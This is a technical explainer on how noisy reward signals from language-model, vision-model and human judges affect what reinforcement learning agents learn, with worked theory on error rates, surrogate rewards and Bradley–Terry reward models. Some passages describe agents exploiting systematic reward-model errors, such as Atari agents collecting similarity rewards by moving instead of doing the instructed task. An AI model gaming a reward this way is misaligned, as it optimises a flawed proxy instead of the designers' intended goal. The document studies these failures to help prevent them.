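# How noise in learned reward signals affects what reinforcement learning agents optimise

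## How a judge's labels become an agent's reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent acts on an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot's workbench. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or a screen of text, and its policy, usually a neural network, chooses an action based on what the agent has observed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, distinguishes the observation from the hidden state of the environment that produces it. For example, a drawer can be open even if the camera image doesn't show it.

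One run from a fresh start to an end point is an episode. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, so the designer's intentions affect the agent only through $r_t$.

A reward is sparse when it is zero at nearly every step. In KeyRoom, a puzzle in MiniHack (a toolkit for building small dungeon tasks from the video game NetHack), the agent must fetch a key in a large room, unlock a smaller one and find the staircase out. It receives a reward of 1 for success and zero for every other step, except for a penalty of 0.01 when an action leaves the screen unchanged. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language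 Model Feedback* that such a reward is simple to define and faithful to the task, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from until it happens to reach the exit.

Richer rewards are also hard to write by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot meant to scramble an egg. A simple reward formula based on the robot's sensors will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. Rewarding novelty alone doesn't help much either. A robot at a desk can keep finding new things to do by waving its arm around in the space above the desk, without ever touching the drawer.

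Designers use a judge to label what the agent observes as progress, success or interest. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the judges were people, who compared video clips one to two seconds long and gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. For exploring agents, the judge is now often a language model or a vision-language model (VLM), which can answer text questions about images. All of these judges make mistakes, which then affect the reward.

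### From pairs of observations to a reward model

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) built a pipeline for NetHack that several later projects reuse. NetHack is a long, difficult dungeon game with randomly generated levels, and it prints a short message ("The door opens.") on 10% to 20% of its screens. To collect observations, the researchers first trained an ordinary agent on the game score for a billion steps, saved 100 episodes at every 100 million steps, and repeated this with ten random seeds. They then drew 500,000 pairs from the resulting set of about ten million observations.

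They then showed the two messages of each pair to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They prompted the model to write down background knowledge about NetHack, analyse both messages, and name the better one or neither. The prompt also included hints that good play means killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs. If the reply contained no readable verdict, the program prompted the model once more, and it discarded the pair if the second reply had none either. The model judged each pair from the messages alone, without the game screen.

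The third step is distillation: training a small network, the reward model, to reproduce the judge's verdicts, so that nobody has to consult the judge while the agent plays. The network gives each observation $o$ a number $r(o)$. To connect such numbers with verdicts about pairs, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{e^{r(o_1)}}{e^{r(o_1)} + e^{r(o_2)}}$$

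The left side is the probability that the judge prefers the first observation. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training picks the scores that make the recorded verdicts as likely as possible, which means minimising the loss

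$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big( y_j \log P(a_j \succ b_j) + (1-y_j)\log P(b_j \succ a_j)\Big)$$

over the $M$ pairs $(a_j, b_j)$, where $y_j$ is 1 if the judge chose the first observation, 0 if it chose the second, and ½ if it chose neither.

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing and the reward has no natural zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, accordingly calls a reward model a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measure. The loss also can't distinguish a mistaken verdict from a close call. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes the observed preferences as a noisy reflection of underlying strengths, and the fit treats all of that noise as a sign that the strengths are close. If a judge prefers an open drawer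 to a closed one in 95% of comparisons, the best-fitting gap between their scores is about 2.9. If carelessness lowers the figure to 80%, the gap falls to about 1.4, as it would if open drawers really were less interesting.

Designers must also decide how to handle ties. Labelling a tie ½ pulls the two scores together, so a reward model like Motif's learns from pairs in which little happens. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) describes a robot-learning system that instead drops every pair in which the judge finds no discernible difference, so its reward model gets no direct training on them.

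Before paying the agent, Klissarov and colleagues rescaled the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then applied a further transformation:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \frac{r(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}} \ \text{ if } r(m) \ge \epsilon, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ is the median score, so scores in the lower half give no reward. The researchers say they do this because an imperfect judge's preferences are noisy, which makes small differences in score unreliable. $N(m)$ counts how often the message $m$ has appeared in the current episode. Dividing the reward by $N(m)^\beta$ acts as an exploration bonus, which favours new messages. With their setting of $\beta = 3$, a message's second appearance gets an eighth of the reward for its first, and its third gets a twenty-seventh. The agent then trains on the resulting reward, either alone or added to the game's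 own reward.

### The image version, and the switch

Few environments print captions, so in *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) applied the pipeline to images. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge and tested the method in MiniHack and Robodesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk with buttons, two blocks, a ball, a sliding cabinet, a drawer and a bin. They collected the first observations with Plan2Explore, an agent that only seeks out what it is uncertain about, over 500,000 steps in MiniHack and a million in Robodesk. For Robodesk, they had GPT-4 judge 200,000 pairs of images. The prompt defined "interesting" fairly concretely: the robot holds or pushes something, presses a button or opens the drawer, or the objects form an arrangement such as a stack. An arm stretched out over nothing counted as uninteresting.

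A related method, *RL-VLM-F* (2024), works in nearly the same way, but its prompt states a task, and the model describes both images before giving a verdict. Stating the task matters because one can check whether a robot has completed it. An exploring agent's true reward, the one its designer intends, is less well defined, so any count of the judge's errors depends on the definition one chooses.

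After the reward model is fitted, SENSEI's agent learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. Part of this network learns to predict the output of the reward model, which is itself a small network trained to imitate GPT-4's verdicts. The policy trains on these predictions rather than on the reward model's output directly. This lets the agent evaluate states it has only simulated, but it adds another layer of approximation.

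Counting messages is impossible where there are none, so Sancaktar and colleagues built the exploration bonus from disagreement. Eight networks each predict the next state, and the variance of their predictions, $r^{\text{dis}}$, serves as the measure of uncertainty. The full reward combines it with the predicted interest $\hat r^{\text{sem}}$:

$$r^{\text{expl}} = \begin{cases} \alpha^{\text{explore}}\,\hat r^{\text{sem}} + \beta^{\text{explore}}\, r^{\text{dis}} & \text{if } \hat r^{\text{sem}} \ge Q_k \\ \alpha^{\text{go}}\,\hat r^{\text{sem}} + \beta^{\text{go}}\, r^{\text{dis}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

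$Q_k$ is a moving estimate of a high quantile of the interest score, the 75th percentile in the main Robodesk runs. When the score was below $Q_k$, the weights were 1 on interest and 0 on uncertainty, so the agent was rewarded only for reaching interesting states. Above $Q_k$, the weights became 0.1 and 1, so the agent was also rewarded for trying things whose outcome it could not yet predict. The arm is meant to move to the drawer handle and then experiment with it.

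Because of the switch, the judge's errors affect the agent's behaviour in a second way. When a dull state scores above $Q_k$, the agent is drawn to it and also explores from it, while reaching an interesting state whose score is too low never triggers the search for uncertainty.

### Similarity scores and direct questions

Labelling pairs and distilling the verdicts is one of three common ways to use a judge. The simplest needs no verdicts. Models of the CLIP family consist of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption land close together in a shared space of vectors. The reward is then the cosine of the angle between the vector for the current image and the vector for a sentence describing the task:

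$$r_t = \frac{\langle F_L(\ell), F_I(o_t)\rangle}{\|F_L(\ell)\|\,\|F_I(o_t)\|}$$

$F_I$ and $F_L$ are the image and text encoders and $\ell$ is the sentence, which in effect becomes the reward function. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), which reports on agents trained purely on such a model's reward, found that more specific wording made for better rewards when the task was to open an app on a phone. However, the score is coarse. It should rise steadily over an expert robot's successful run, but *Preference VLM* (2025) finds that it captures only some of the progress. Sentences can also have similar vectors because they use similar words. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which share most of their words but lead to very different states.

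The remaining way is to ask the model directly. *VLAW* (2026), a paper on training robot policies, describes a judge that receives 16 frames from an attempt and answers whether the attempt succeeded. Its yes-or-no answers were too optimistic, so *VLAW* instead uses the probability the model gave to "yes" and accepts only attempts above 0.8. A stricter threshold like this accepts fewer failed attempts but may reject some successful ones.

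Querying the judge at every step is usually impractical, although querying it once per attempt is feasible. Zheng and colleagues' system, ONI, plays NetHack at around 30,000 steps a second. Its language model, running alongside on a separate machine, labelled roughly 810,000 captions over a training run of two billion steps, or about one caption for every 2,500 steps. The researchers tried three ways to assign rewards to the rest. A lookup table rewards captions the judge has labelled helpful and gives zero to any it has not yet seen, so good events go unrewarded until their labels arrive. A classifier generalises to similar captions but gives the same reward for a few gold pieces as for hundreds. The third option is a ranking model trained on pairs of captions, as in Motif.

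### A judge written by hand

For Robodesk, Sancaktar and colleagues also wrote a judge in code. It reads positions and velocities directly from the simulator and labels a state interesting if any object is moving, if the drawer is open, if the gripper is very close to the handle of the drawer or cabinet or almost touching a block, or if the blocks form a stack. They meant it to show how well the method could do without the noise of a VLM. Its rules largely overlap with the GPT-4 prompt, so the two judges measure roughly the same thing by different means.

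A hand-written judge doesn't use images, so it can't misread them, but its rules can still reward the wrong things. The rule about moving objects counts the ball only when the gripper is near it. Someone had to foresee that the rule would otherwise keep rewarding motion the robot was no longer causing, because the simulated ball rolls without friction. The rule about handles still rewards hovering. The verdicts also go through distillation, so replacing GPT-4 with code removes only the judge's share of the error.

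The two kinds of judge overlapped in this project too. The researchers used the hand-written judge to select which pairs GPT-4 would see, so that the 200,000 pairs would contain real contrasts.

### Kinds of error, and where they enter

A false positive is a reward for something the agent did not achieve. Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, where a similarity score may reward the agent as soon as it has the tool. A false negative is a missing reward for something the agent did achieve. SENSEI's side-on camera view of Robodesk is a likely source of these, because it does not show the buttons' lights well, so an image of a successful press can look like one in which nothing has happened.

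How an error is distributed matters as much as its direction. Given the true reward, a random error does not depend on what the agent did or saw. Christiano and colleagues included such errors in their fit by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the comparison. Half of those answers will be right by chance, so random answering makes 5% of all verdicts wrong. A systematic error is tied to some feature of the observation and recurs whenever that feature appears. For example, Klissarov and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages, regardless of their content.

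An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the agent can trigger often enough for training to reinforce the behaviour that triggers it. Some systematic errors aren't exploitable because the agent can't cause the trigger. When Klissarov and colleagues prompted the judge to favour going down the dungeon, the resulting reward model ranked "You are lucky! Full moon tonight." higher, but no policy can cause a full moon. By contrast, Huang and colleagues saw agents in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge collect similarity rewards by moving in some direction, which is easy, instead of performing the well-timed actions the instructions called for.

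The message "It's a wall." is a borderline case. It is among the messages that Motif's reward model rated highest, although the researchers class walking into a wall as a neutral event, and an agent can do this repeatedly. Dividing the reward by the message's count raised to the power $\beta$ limits how much the agent can gain from repetition. With $\beta = 3$, successive rewards shrink as 1, 1/8, 1/27 and so on, so they add up to at most about 1.2 times the first, however often the message recurs in an episode.

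These errors enter at four points, starting with the observation. In Robodesk's standard overhead view, the arm often hid the objects, so Sancaktar and colleagues moved the camera to the side. They also showed GPT-4 each pair twice, from a right and a left viewpoint, and kept only the pairs for which the two answers agreed, about 70% of them. This filter removes mistakes that GPT-4 makes from only one viewpoint, but not those it makes from both.

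In MiniHack, the judge, GPT-4, sometimes mistook the entrance staircase for the exit, so the researchers painted over entrance staircases to look like floor. GPT-4 also rejected some images as content violations, possibly because the character's horned helmet looked demonic, so the researchers gave every character a Hawaiian shirt and a straw hat instead. Such fixes depend on someone looking through the labels and spotting the pattern.

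The reward model is a small network trained on a finite set of verdicts, so fitting it may blur distinctions that the judge drew correctly. It may also smooth over the judge's random errors when correctly judged pairs far outnumber similar misjudged ones. Sancaktar and colleagues tried 18 training configurations and kept the one with the lowest loss on verdicts held back from training. This is sensible, but the loss measures agreement with the judge, so a reward model that has learned the judge's systematic bias scores better than one that hasn't.

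Noise enters last when the agent reaches states the judge never labelled. In Robodesk, Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm, so many of the images GPT-4 judged showed arm stretches. As the new agent gets better at handling objects, it moves further from the images used to fit the reward model. Motif's reward model likewise stayed fixed throughout the agent's training. The obvious remedy is to collect new labels as the agent learns. Christiano and colleagues kept sending new clips to their human judges as the agent improved, and reported that this stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. ONI labels the agent's own experience as it plays, and Sancaktar and colleagues propose a second round of labelling on SENSEI's own runs. New labels bring the reward model up to date with the agent, but they still contain the judge's systematic errors.

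## Theory: errors that shrink the signal and slow learning

Suppose a judge answers one yes-or-no question about each attempt, such as whether the robot opened the drawer, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. If the judge's errors are random, two rates describe them. The false-positive rate, $\rho_+$, is the probability of a yes when the drawer stayed shut, and the false-negative rate, $\rho_-$, is the probability of a no when it opened.

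A failed attempt earns $\rho_+$ on average, and a successful one earns $1-\rho_-$. With $r^*$ for the true reward (0 or 1) and $\tilde r$ for the reward the agent actually gets, one equation covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho_+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho_+-\rho_-$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on imperfect checkers for language models, uses this equation to model error. A behaviour that succeeds with probability $s$ earns an average reward of $\rho_+ + Js$. The false-positive term $\rho_+$ is the same for every behaviour, so it cancels when two behaviours are compared. The gap between their average rewards is $J(s_1 - s_2)$, the true gap multiplied by the signal factor $J$.

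If $J$ is positive, the better behaviour still earns more on average, but by a smaller margin. If $J$ is zero, every behaviour earns the same on average. This happens whenever the judge is equally likely to approve successes and failures. For example, a judge that approves 30% of attempts regardless of the outcome has a false-positive rate of 30%, a false-negative rate of 70% and a $J$ of zero. If $J$ is negative, failure earns more than success, and training makes the agent worse. The verdicts still carry information, so reversing them all would make the judge useful, but someone has to notice the problem first.

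The constant $\rho_+$ is harmless when each attempt gets exactly one label. But when the judge labels every step, the agent collects an extra $\rho_+$ for each step it adds to the episode, and this can change which behaviour gets the most reward.

$J$ also differs from accuracy, the share of correct verdicts. If only 1% of attempts succeed, a judge that always answers no is right 99% of the time, but its $J$ is zero and the agent can learn nothing from it. At the same success rate, a judge with 10% false positives and 30% false negatives is right about 90% of the time. Swapping its two error rates lowers its accuracy to about 70% but leaves $J$ at 0.6. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of language models trained on noisy rewards, urges caution about its own results because swapping the two rates changes a judge's accuracy unless half of all attempts succeed.

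### What a smaller signal costs

Take the judge with 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, and two behaviours that truly succeed 60% and 50% of the time. Their average rewards are

$$0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.46 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.40$$

so a ten-point lead looks like a six-point lead. To see what this costs, compare the lead with its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. If the agent tries each behaviour $n$ times and they earn a reward with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, the standard error is

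$$\sqrt{\frac{q_1(1-q_1) + q_2(1-q_2)}{n}}$$

A common rule of thumb is to trust a lead once it is twice the standard error. That takes 196 attempts at each behaviour with a perfect judge and about 543 with the noisy one. The noise hardly changes the standard error for a given number of attempts, because the rewards were already about as unpredictable as coin tosses. But it shrinks the lead to 0.6 times its original size. Since the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of attempts, making up for the smaller lead takes $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$ times the data.

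Exploring agents usually start from a much worse position. Suppose one behaviour opens the drawer in 1% of attempts and the other never does. With a perfect judge, the same rule gives about 400 attempts each to tell them apart. With the noisy judge, they earn rewards 10.6% and 10% of the time, and telling them apart takes about 20,500 attempts each, roughly 52 times as many. Nearly all of the extra attempts are needed because of false positives, which outnumber correctly rewarded successes by about fourteen to one. A judge with no false positives and 40% false negatives also has a $J$ of 0.6, but it would need only about 660 attempts. So when success is rare and two judges have equal $J$, a designer should prefer the one with fewer false positives, even though it misses more successes.

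Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how such errors affect a policy as it trains. They analysed GRPO, a training method for language models that samples several answers to the same question and scores each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a bad answer. On average it changes as

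$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Everything on the right apart from $J$ and the minus sign is positive. So if $J$ is positive, bad answers die out; if it is zero, nothing systematic happens; and if it is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate": errors change how long the policy takes to get there but not where it ends up. In their own tests on a code-writing language model, the direction of learning changed at $J=0$, as predicted.

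Errors also change $\sigma(p)$, so the slowdown isn't simply a factor of $J$. For the same noisy judge, $J/\sigma$ is about 61% of its value under a perfect judge when half the answers are bad, but only 19% when 99% are bad. A perfect judge's rewards hardly vary at that stage, so dividing by their small standard deviation gives each rare success a large weight, whereas the noisy judge's false positives keep the standard deviation large.

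False negatives also slow learning near the end of training. With a perfect judge, the share of bad answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, so doubling the training time $t$ cuts it to a quarter. With any false negatives, the share eventually falls as $1/t$, so doubling the training time only halves it.

These results describe the average update and ignore randomness in which answers the policy samples. They also assume that the policy sometimes succeeds from the start. If $p$ is exactly 1, it stays there, however good the judge is. For example, a robot arm that never reaches the drawer can't learn to open it from a label about open drawers. The "fate" in the slogan also refers to unlimited training. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random errors lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, which it always is in practice.

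### Noise over a long episode

So far the judge has given one label per attempt. Many of the systems that use a judge for exploration pay the agent at every step, so the errors add up in the return. If the noise at step $t$ has variance $v_t$ and is independent from one step to the next, the variances simply add, weighted by the discount:

$$\text{Var}(\text{noise in } G) = \sum_t \gamma^{2t}\, v_t$$

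Without discounting, and with the same variance $v$ at each of $T$ steps, this comes to $Tv$, so the standard deviation of the noise grows with the square root of the episode's length.

Whether this matters depends on how the true reward is spread over the episode. Suppose a dungeon task lasts 200 steps and has one true reward, for reaching the staircase. After every step, the judge gives a verdict on whether the agent has just reached it, with the same 10% and 30% error rates. An episode yields about 20 false rewards, with a standard deviation of 4.2, while reaching the staircase adds only 0.6 rewards on average. By the rule of thumb above, telling an agent that always reaches the staircase from one that never does takes about 400 episodes of each. If the judge gave one verdict at the end of the episode instead, four of each would be enough.

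Discounting limits how much noise builds up. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the sum of the weights can't exceed about 50, so even a very long episode contributes no more noise than about 50 undiscounted steps. However, discounting also shrinks rewards that come late, such as the one for the staircase.

The problem disappears when good behaviour earns more reward at every step, as it might when a robot has to keep an object moving. The true gap between two behaviours then grows in proportion to the episode length $T$, while the noise grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, so longer episodes make the better behaviour easier to identify. Asking a judge about every step is a poor idea mainly when the correct answer is "no" at nearly every step.

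The analysis so far assumes that the judge makes a fresh error each time, but a distilled reward model always returns the same number for the same observation. If a designer trains one on plentiful yes-or-no labels with random errors, the network's best prediction for each observation is the average label, $\rho_+ + J r^*$. The factor $J$ still shrinks the signal, but most of the step-to-step noise is gone. However, any labelling errors that the fit didn't average out are now permanent. If the reward model overrates a particular view of the closed drawer, it does so in every episode, so running more episodes won't average the error away.

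### Correcting for known error rates

Since random errors turn a true reward of $r^*$ into $\rho_+ + Jr^*$ on average, a designer who knows both rates can undo the damage by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by $J$:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_+}{J}$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) calls this the surrogate reward. For the judge with 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, a yes becomes 1.5 and a no becomes about −0.17. On average, a true success then earns $0.7 \times 1.5 - 0.3 \times 0.17 = 1$ and a true failure earns $0.1 \times 1.5 - 0.9 \times 0.17 = 0$, as the designer intended.

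The correction increases the reward's variance, because dividing a random quantity by $J$ divides its variance by $J^2$. At $J = 0.6$ the corrected reward has 2.8 times the variance of the uncorrected one, and at $J = 0.1$ it has 100 times. Wang and colleagues prove that the variance is at most $4R_{\max}^2/J^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. This bound grows without limit as $J$ approaches zero, and at zero the correction is undefined because it would divide by zero.

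The correction restores the gap between the two behaviours from six points to ten, but it magnifies the scatter by the same factor, so telling them apart still takes 543 attempts. It can't recover information that the judge never supplied. It does restore the reward's scale, which matters when the designer adds the judge's reward to something else, such as an exploration bonus or a penalty for wasted moves, because errors otherwise shrink the judge's reward and leave the other term unchanged. It also removes the unearned $\rho_+$ from every step and, if $J$ is negative, corrects the reversed reward so that better behaviour scores higher.

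With more than two levels of reward, a single number no longer describes the errors, so Wang and colleagues use a confusion matrix $C$. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the probability that the agent receives reward level $k$ when the true level is $j$. If $C$ has an inverse, they multiply it by the list of true levels to get the surrogate values. For two levels, the determinant of $C$ is $J$. They handle continuous rewards by dividing the range into intervals and treating each interval as a level.

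They also prove that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, still converges to the best policy with surrogate rewards, given the usual conditions on its learning rate. For a variant of the algorithm, they give an upper bound on the number of samples it needs. The bound is proportional to $1/J^2$ for yes-or-no rewards, as in the example above. Without discounting, it also grows as $T^3$, where $T$ is the number of steps. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of estimates the algorithm makes. The other two arise because a total error of at most $\epsilon$ allows an error of only $\epsilon/T$ at each step, and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. The bound assumes that the algorithm can sample any action in any state on request, which an agent exploring a dungeon can't do.

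In practice, the error rates have to be estimated. Wang and colleagues propose a method that records the rewards observed for each state-action pair, treats the most frequent one as the true reward, and counts how often the others appear. In a small test environment, they started with the error rates used here, 10% and 30%, and changed them three times during training. The method's estimates followed the changes because it kept only recent rewards.

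This works only if the true reward for each state and action is always the same. If an action earned a reward 70% of the time, it might always succeed but have a 30% false negative rate, or it might succeed 70% of the time and be judged perfectly. The recorded rewards would look the same in both cases. The majority vote also fails when more than half of successes go unrewarded, even if $J$ is positive. With 10% false positives and 60% false negatives, $J$ is 0.3, but the vote would label every action a failure.

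With a distilled reward model, a vote over repeated visits would always be unanimous, so the estimated error rate would be zero. The error rates for a pipeline like Motif's therefore have to come from outside the training loop, for instance from people checking a sample of the judge's labels.

*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) presents a method meant to relax several of these requirements. The method trains a network, the reward critic, alongside the agent. The critic takes in the state, action and next state, and predicts the distribution of the observed reward over a set of intervals. The method treats the most likely interval as the true one and shifts the observed reward into it. For example, if the critic assigns the highest probability to the fifth interval and the observed reward falls in the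 second, the method adds three interval widths to the reward.

The critic doesn't need the error rates in advance, and it works with continuous rewards. Because it is a network, it also generalises across similar states, so the agent doesn't have to revisit exactly the same state. The basic version still needs the range of rewards and the number of intervals that the errors act on. A more general version estimates both. It estimates the number of intervals by training several critics with different numbers and comparing their losses, which rise until the number matches the true one and then level off. It estimates the range from the 1st and 99th percentiles of recent rewards. Chen and colleagues report that their methods achieved the best return, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 settings on simulated robots, while the best competing method did so in 11.

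Two assumptions remain. The correct interval must be the most frequent one, and the distribution of errors must depend only on the true reward. For a yes-or-no label, the first assumption means that both error rates must be below one half, which is stricter than requiring a positive $J$. The second rules out systematic errors. If a judge overrates long messages, as Llama 2 did in NetHack, a critic that receives the messages as input will learn to predict high rewards for long ones, because it cannot distinguish the inflated rewards from correct ones.

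### When the labels are comparisons

Motif, SENSEI and similar systems ask which of two observations is better, and the effect of random errors on such labels is less tidy. Suppose that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the verdicts get flipped at random. If the judge would otherwise prefer the first observation with probability $P$, it now does so with probability

$$\tilde P = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)P$$

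This is the earlier equation with both error rates equal to $\epsilon$, so $J = 1 - 2\epsilon$. With 20% of labels flipped, $J$ is again 0.6. The Bradley–Terry fit converts the probability $\tilde P$ into a gap between two scores, $\log\big(\tilde P/(1-\tilde P)\big)$, instead of using it directly as a reward. This conversion distorts large gaps much more than small ones.

A true gap of 4 means that the judge prefers the better observation 98.2% of the time. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers this to 78.9%, for which the best-fitting gap is 1.32. A true gap of 1 corresponds to 73.1%, which falls to 63.9%, and the fitted gap is 0.57. The better observation still scores higher in both cases. But the larger gap was four times the smaller one, and now it is only 2.3 times as large. The same calculation for other gaps and error rates gives the following fitted values, with each pair taken on its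 own and labels in unlimited supply:

| True gap | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

The fitted gap in each column has a ceiling. If one label in five is wrong, no observation can beat another in more than 80% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. Above a true gap of about 4, the reward model gives big and enormous improvements nearly the same fitted gap. Very small gaps shrink to about $J$ times their true size. More labels won't fix this, because the fit converges to the wrong values.

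Rescaling the scores, as Motif does, won't fix this either. It would cancel a uniform shrinkage but leaves the proportions between scores unchanged. A reinforcement learning agent adds up rewards over an episode, so those proportions can determine whether it pursues one large reward or several small ones. They wouldn't affect an agent that only had to choose the higher of two scores.

A designer who knows the flip rate can account for it when fitting the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did for their human judges. When the true gap is large, though, a small error in the assumed rate can change the corrected gap a lot. For the pair with a true gap of 4 and 20% flipped labels, assuming a rate of 19% gives a corrected gap of 3.4, and assuming 21% gives 6.6.

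The gaps between scores change again when the reward model has to score many observations at once, because each observation gets only one score and the gaps have to add up. For example, if three observations have true scores of 0, 1 and 5 and 20% of labels are flipped, fitting each pair separately would give gaps of 0.57 between the first and second, 1.32 between the second and third, and 1.36 between the first and third. The first two gaps add up to 1.89, not 1.36, so no set of scores can match all three. If the judge compares each pair equally often, the best compromise is scores of 0, 0.43 and 1.57.

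The order stays the same in this example. With enough labels, it always does when the judge compares every pair equally often, because an observation's fitted score then rises with its total share of wins, and random flips don't change which observation wins more.

Without that balance, the fit can even rank observations in the wrong order. Suppose the judge compares a closed drawer directly with a fully open one, which is truly better by 4. The closed drawer is linked to a pressed button, truly better by 3, only through two intermediate observations, in three steps of 1 each. The fit scores the open drawer 1.32 above the closed drawer and the pressed button 1.71 above the closed drawer (three steps of 0.57), so it ranks the button above the open drawer. This reversal happens even though the errors are perfectly random, because of which pairs the judge happened to compare.

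Drawing pairs at random, as Klissarov and colleagues did for Motif, makes a lopsided pattern like this less likely. However, their pairs could cover at most about a tenth of the saved observations, so the network has to generalise to the rest by treating similar observations alike. This reduces the effect of random flips, since errors on similar pairs partly cancel, but it also means that few comparisons may connect two distant kinds of observation.

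### Reward variance and flat objectives

Preference noise squeezes scores together, and squeezed scores slow learning even when their order is perfect. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this for language models. The usual way of rating a reward model is by accuracy, here meaning the share of pairs of outputs that it ranks correctly. They show that accuracy leaves out something that training depends on, the reward variance:

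$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two outputs drawn from the current policy $\pi$. The variance is large if outputs the policy is likely to produce get clearly different rewards. Reward differences among outputs it almost never produces have little effect on the variance.

The simplest kind of policy shows why this matters. Give each output its own adjustable number, and let the softmax function turn these numbers into probabilities $\pi(y)$. Raising the number for output $y$ changes the expected reward at a rate of

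$$\pi(y)\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. If every likely output earns close to the average, all of these rates are close to zero. The objective is then nearly flat around the current policy, and training has almost no slope to follow.

A small slope at the start needn't be fatal if it steepens quickly. The main work in the proof is to rule this out: when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well. Razin and colleagues conclude that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

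$$t \ge \frac{c}{V^{1/3}}$$

where $V$ is the average reward variance under the initial policy. The bound applies to the reward the agent trains on and to the true reward alike. The constant $c$ depends on the size of the desired improvement, the maximum length of an output, how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters, and the strength of any penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

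Shrinking all differences between rewards to a tenth of their size cuts the variance by a factor of 100 and makes this minimum time about 4.6 times as long. The actual delay can be longer. Without a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, for example, every slope would be a tenth as steep and training would take exactly ten times as long.

The theorem assumes a softmax policy, rewards within a fixed range, exact gradients and infinitesimally small training steps. Real training estimates gradients from samples, which makes a nearly flat objective even harder to optimise. Razin and colleagues state that the analysis extends easily to any reinforcement learning environment with a softmax policy, but they tested it only on language models.

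The theorem helps explain why designers accept imperfect judges for exploring agents. Suppose a robot opens the drawer in one episode out of a thousand. A perfect reward for opening it has a variance of about 0.001, so the robot's objective is almost flat. A judge that also rewards touching the handle, which happens in one episode out of ten, raises the variance to about 0.09. This judge rewards some failures, but it gives the robot a gradient to follow.

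Razin and colleagues also prove, for the simple kind of policy described above, that the same reward model can be useful to one agent and useless to another. For example, a reward model that finely distinguishes ways of handling a block gives nearly constant rewards to a robot arm that never comes near the block. Rescaling the scores over a fixed collection of observations, as Motif does, therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent's rewards will vary much, because the collection may be far more varied than the agent's current behaviour.

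People use the word "noise" for three separate problems here. Scatter means the same behaviour gets different rewards on different attempts, which average out over more attempts. Compression means different behaviours get nearly the same reward on average. Inaccuracy means the worse behaviour gets the higher average reward, so longer training reinforces the mistake. Random errors on a yes-or-no label cause scatter and compression, but they don't cause inaccuracy as long as $J$ is positive. A distilled reward model that adds a fixed bonus for long messages is inaccurate but has no scatter.

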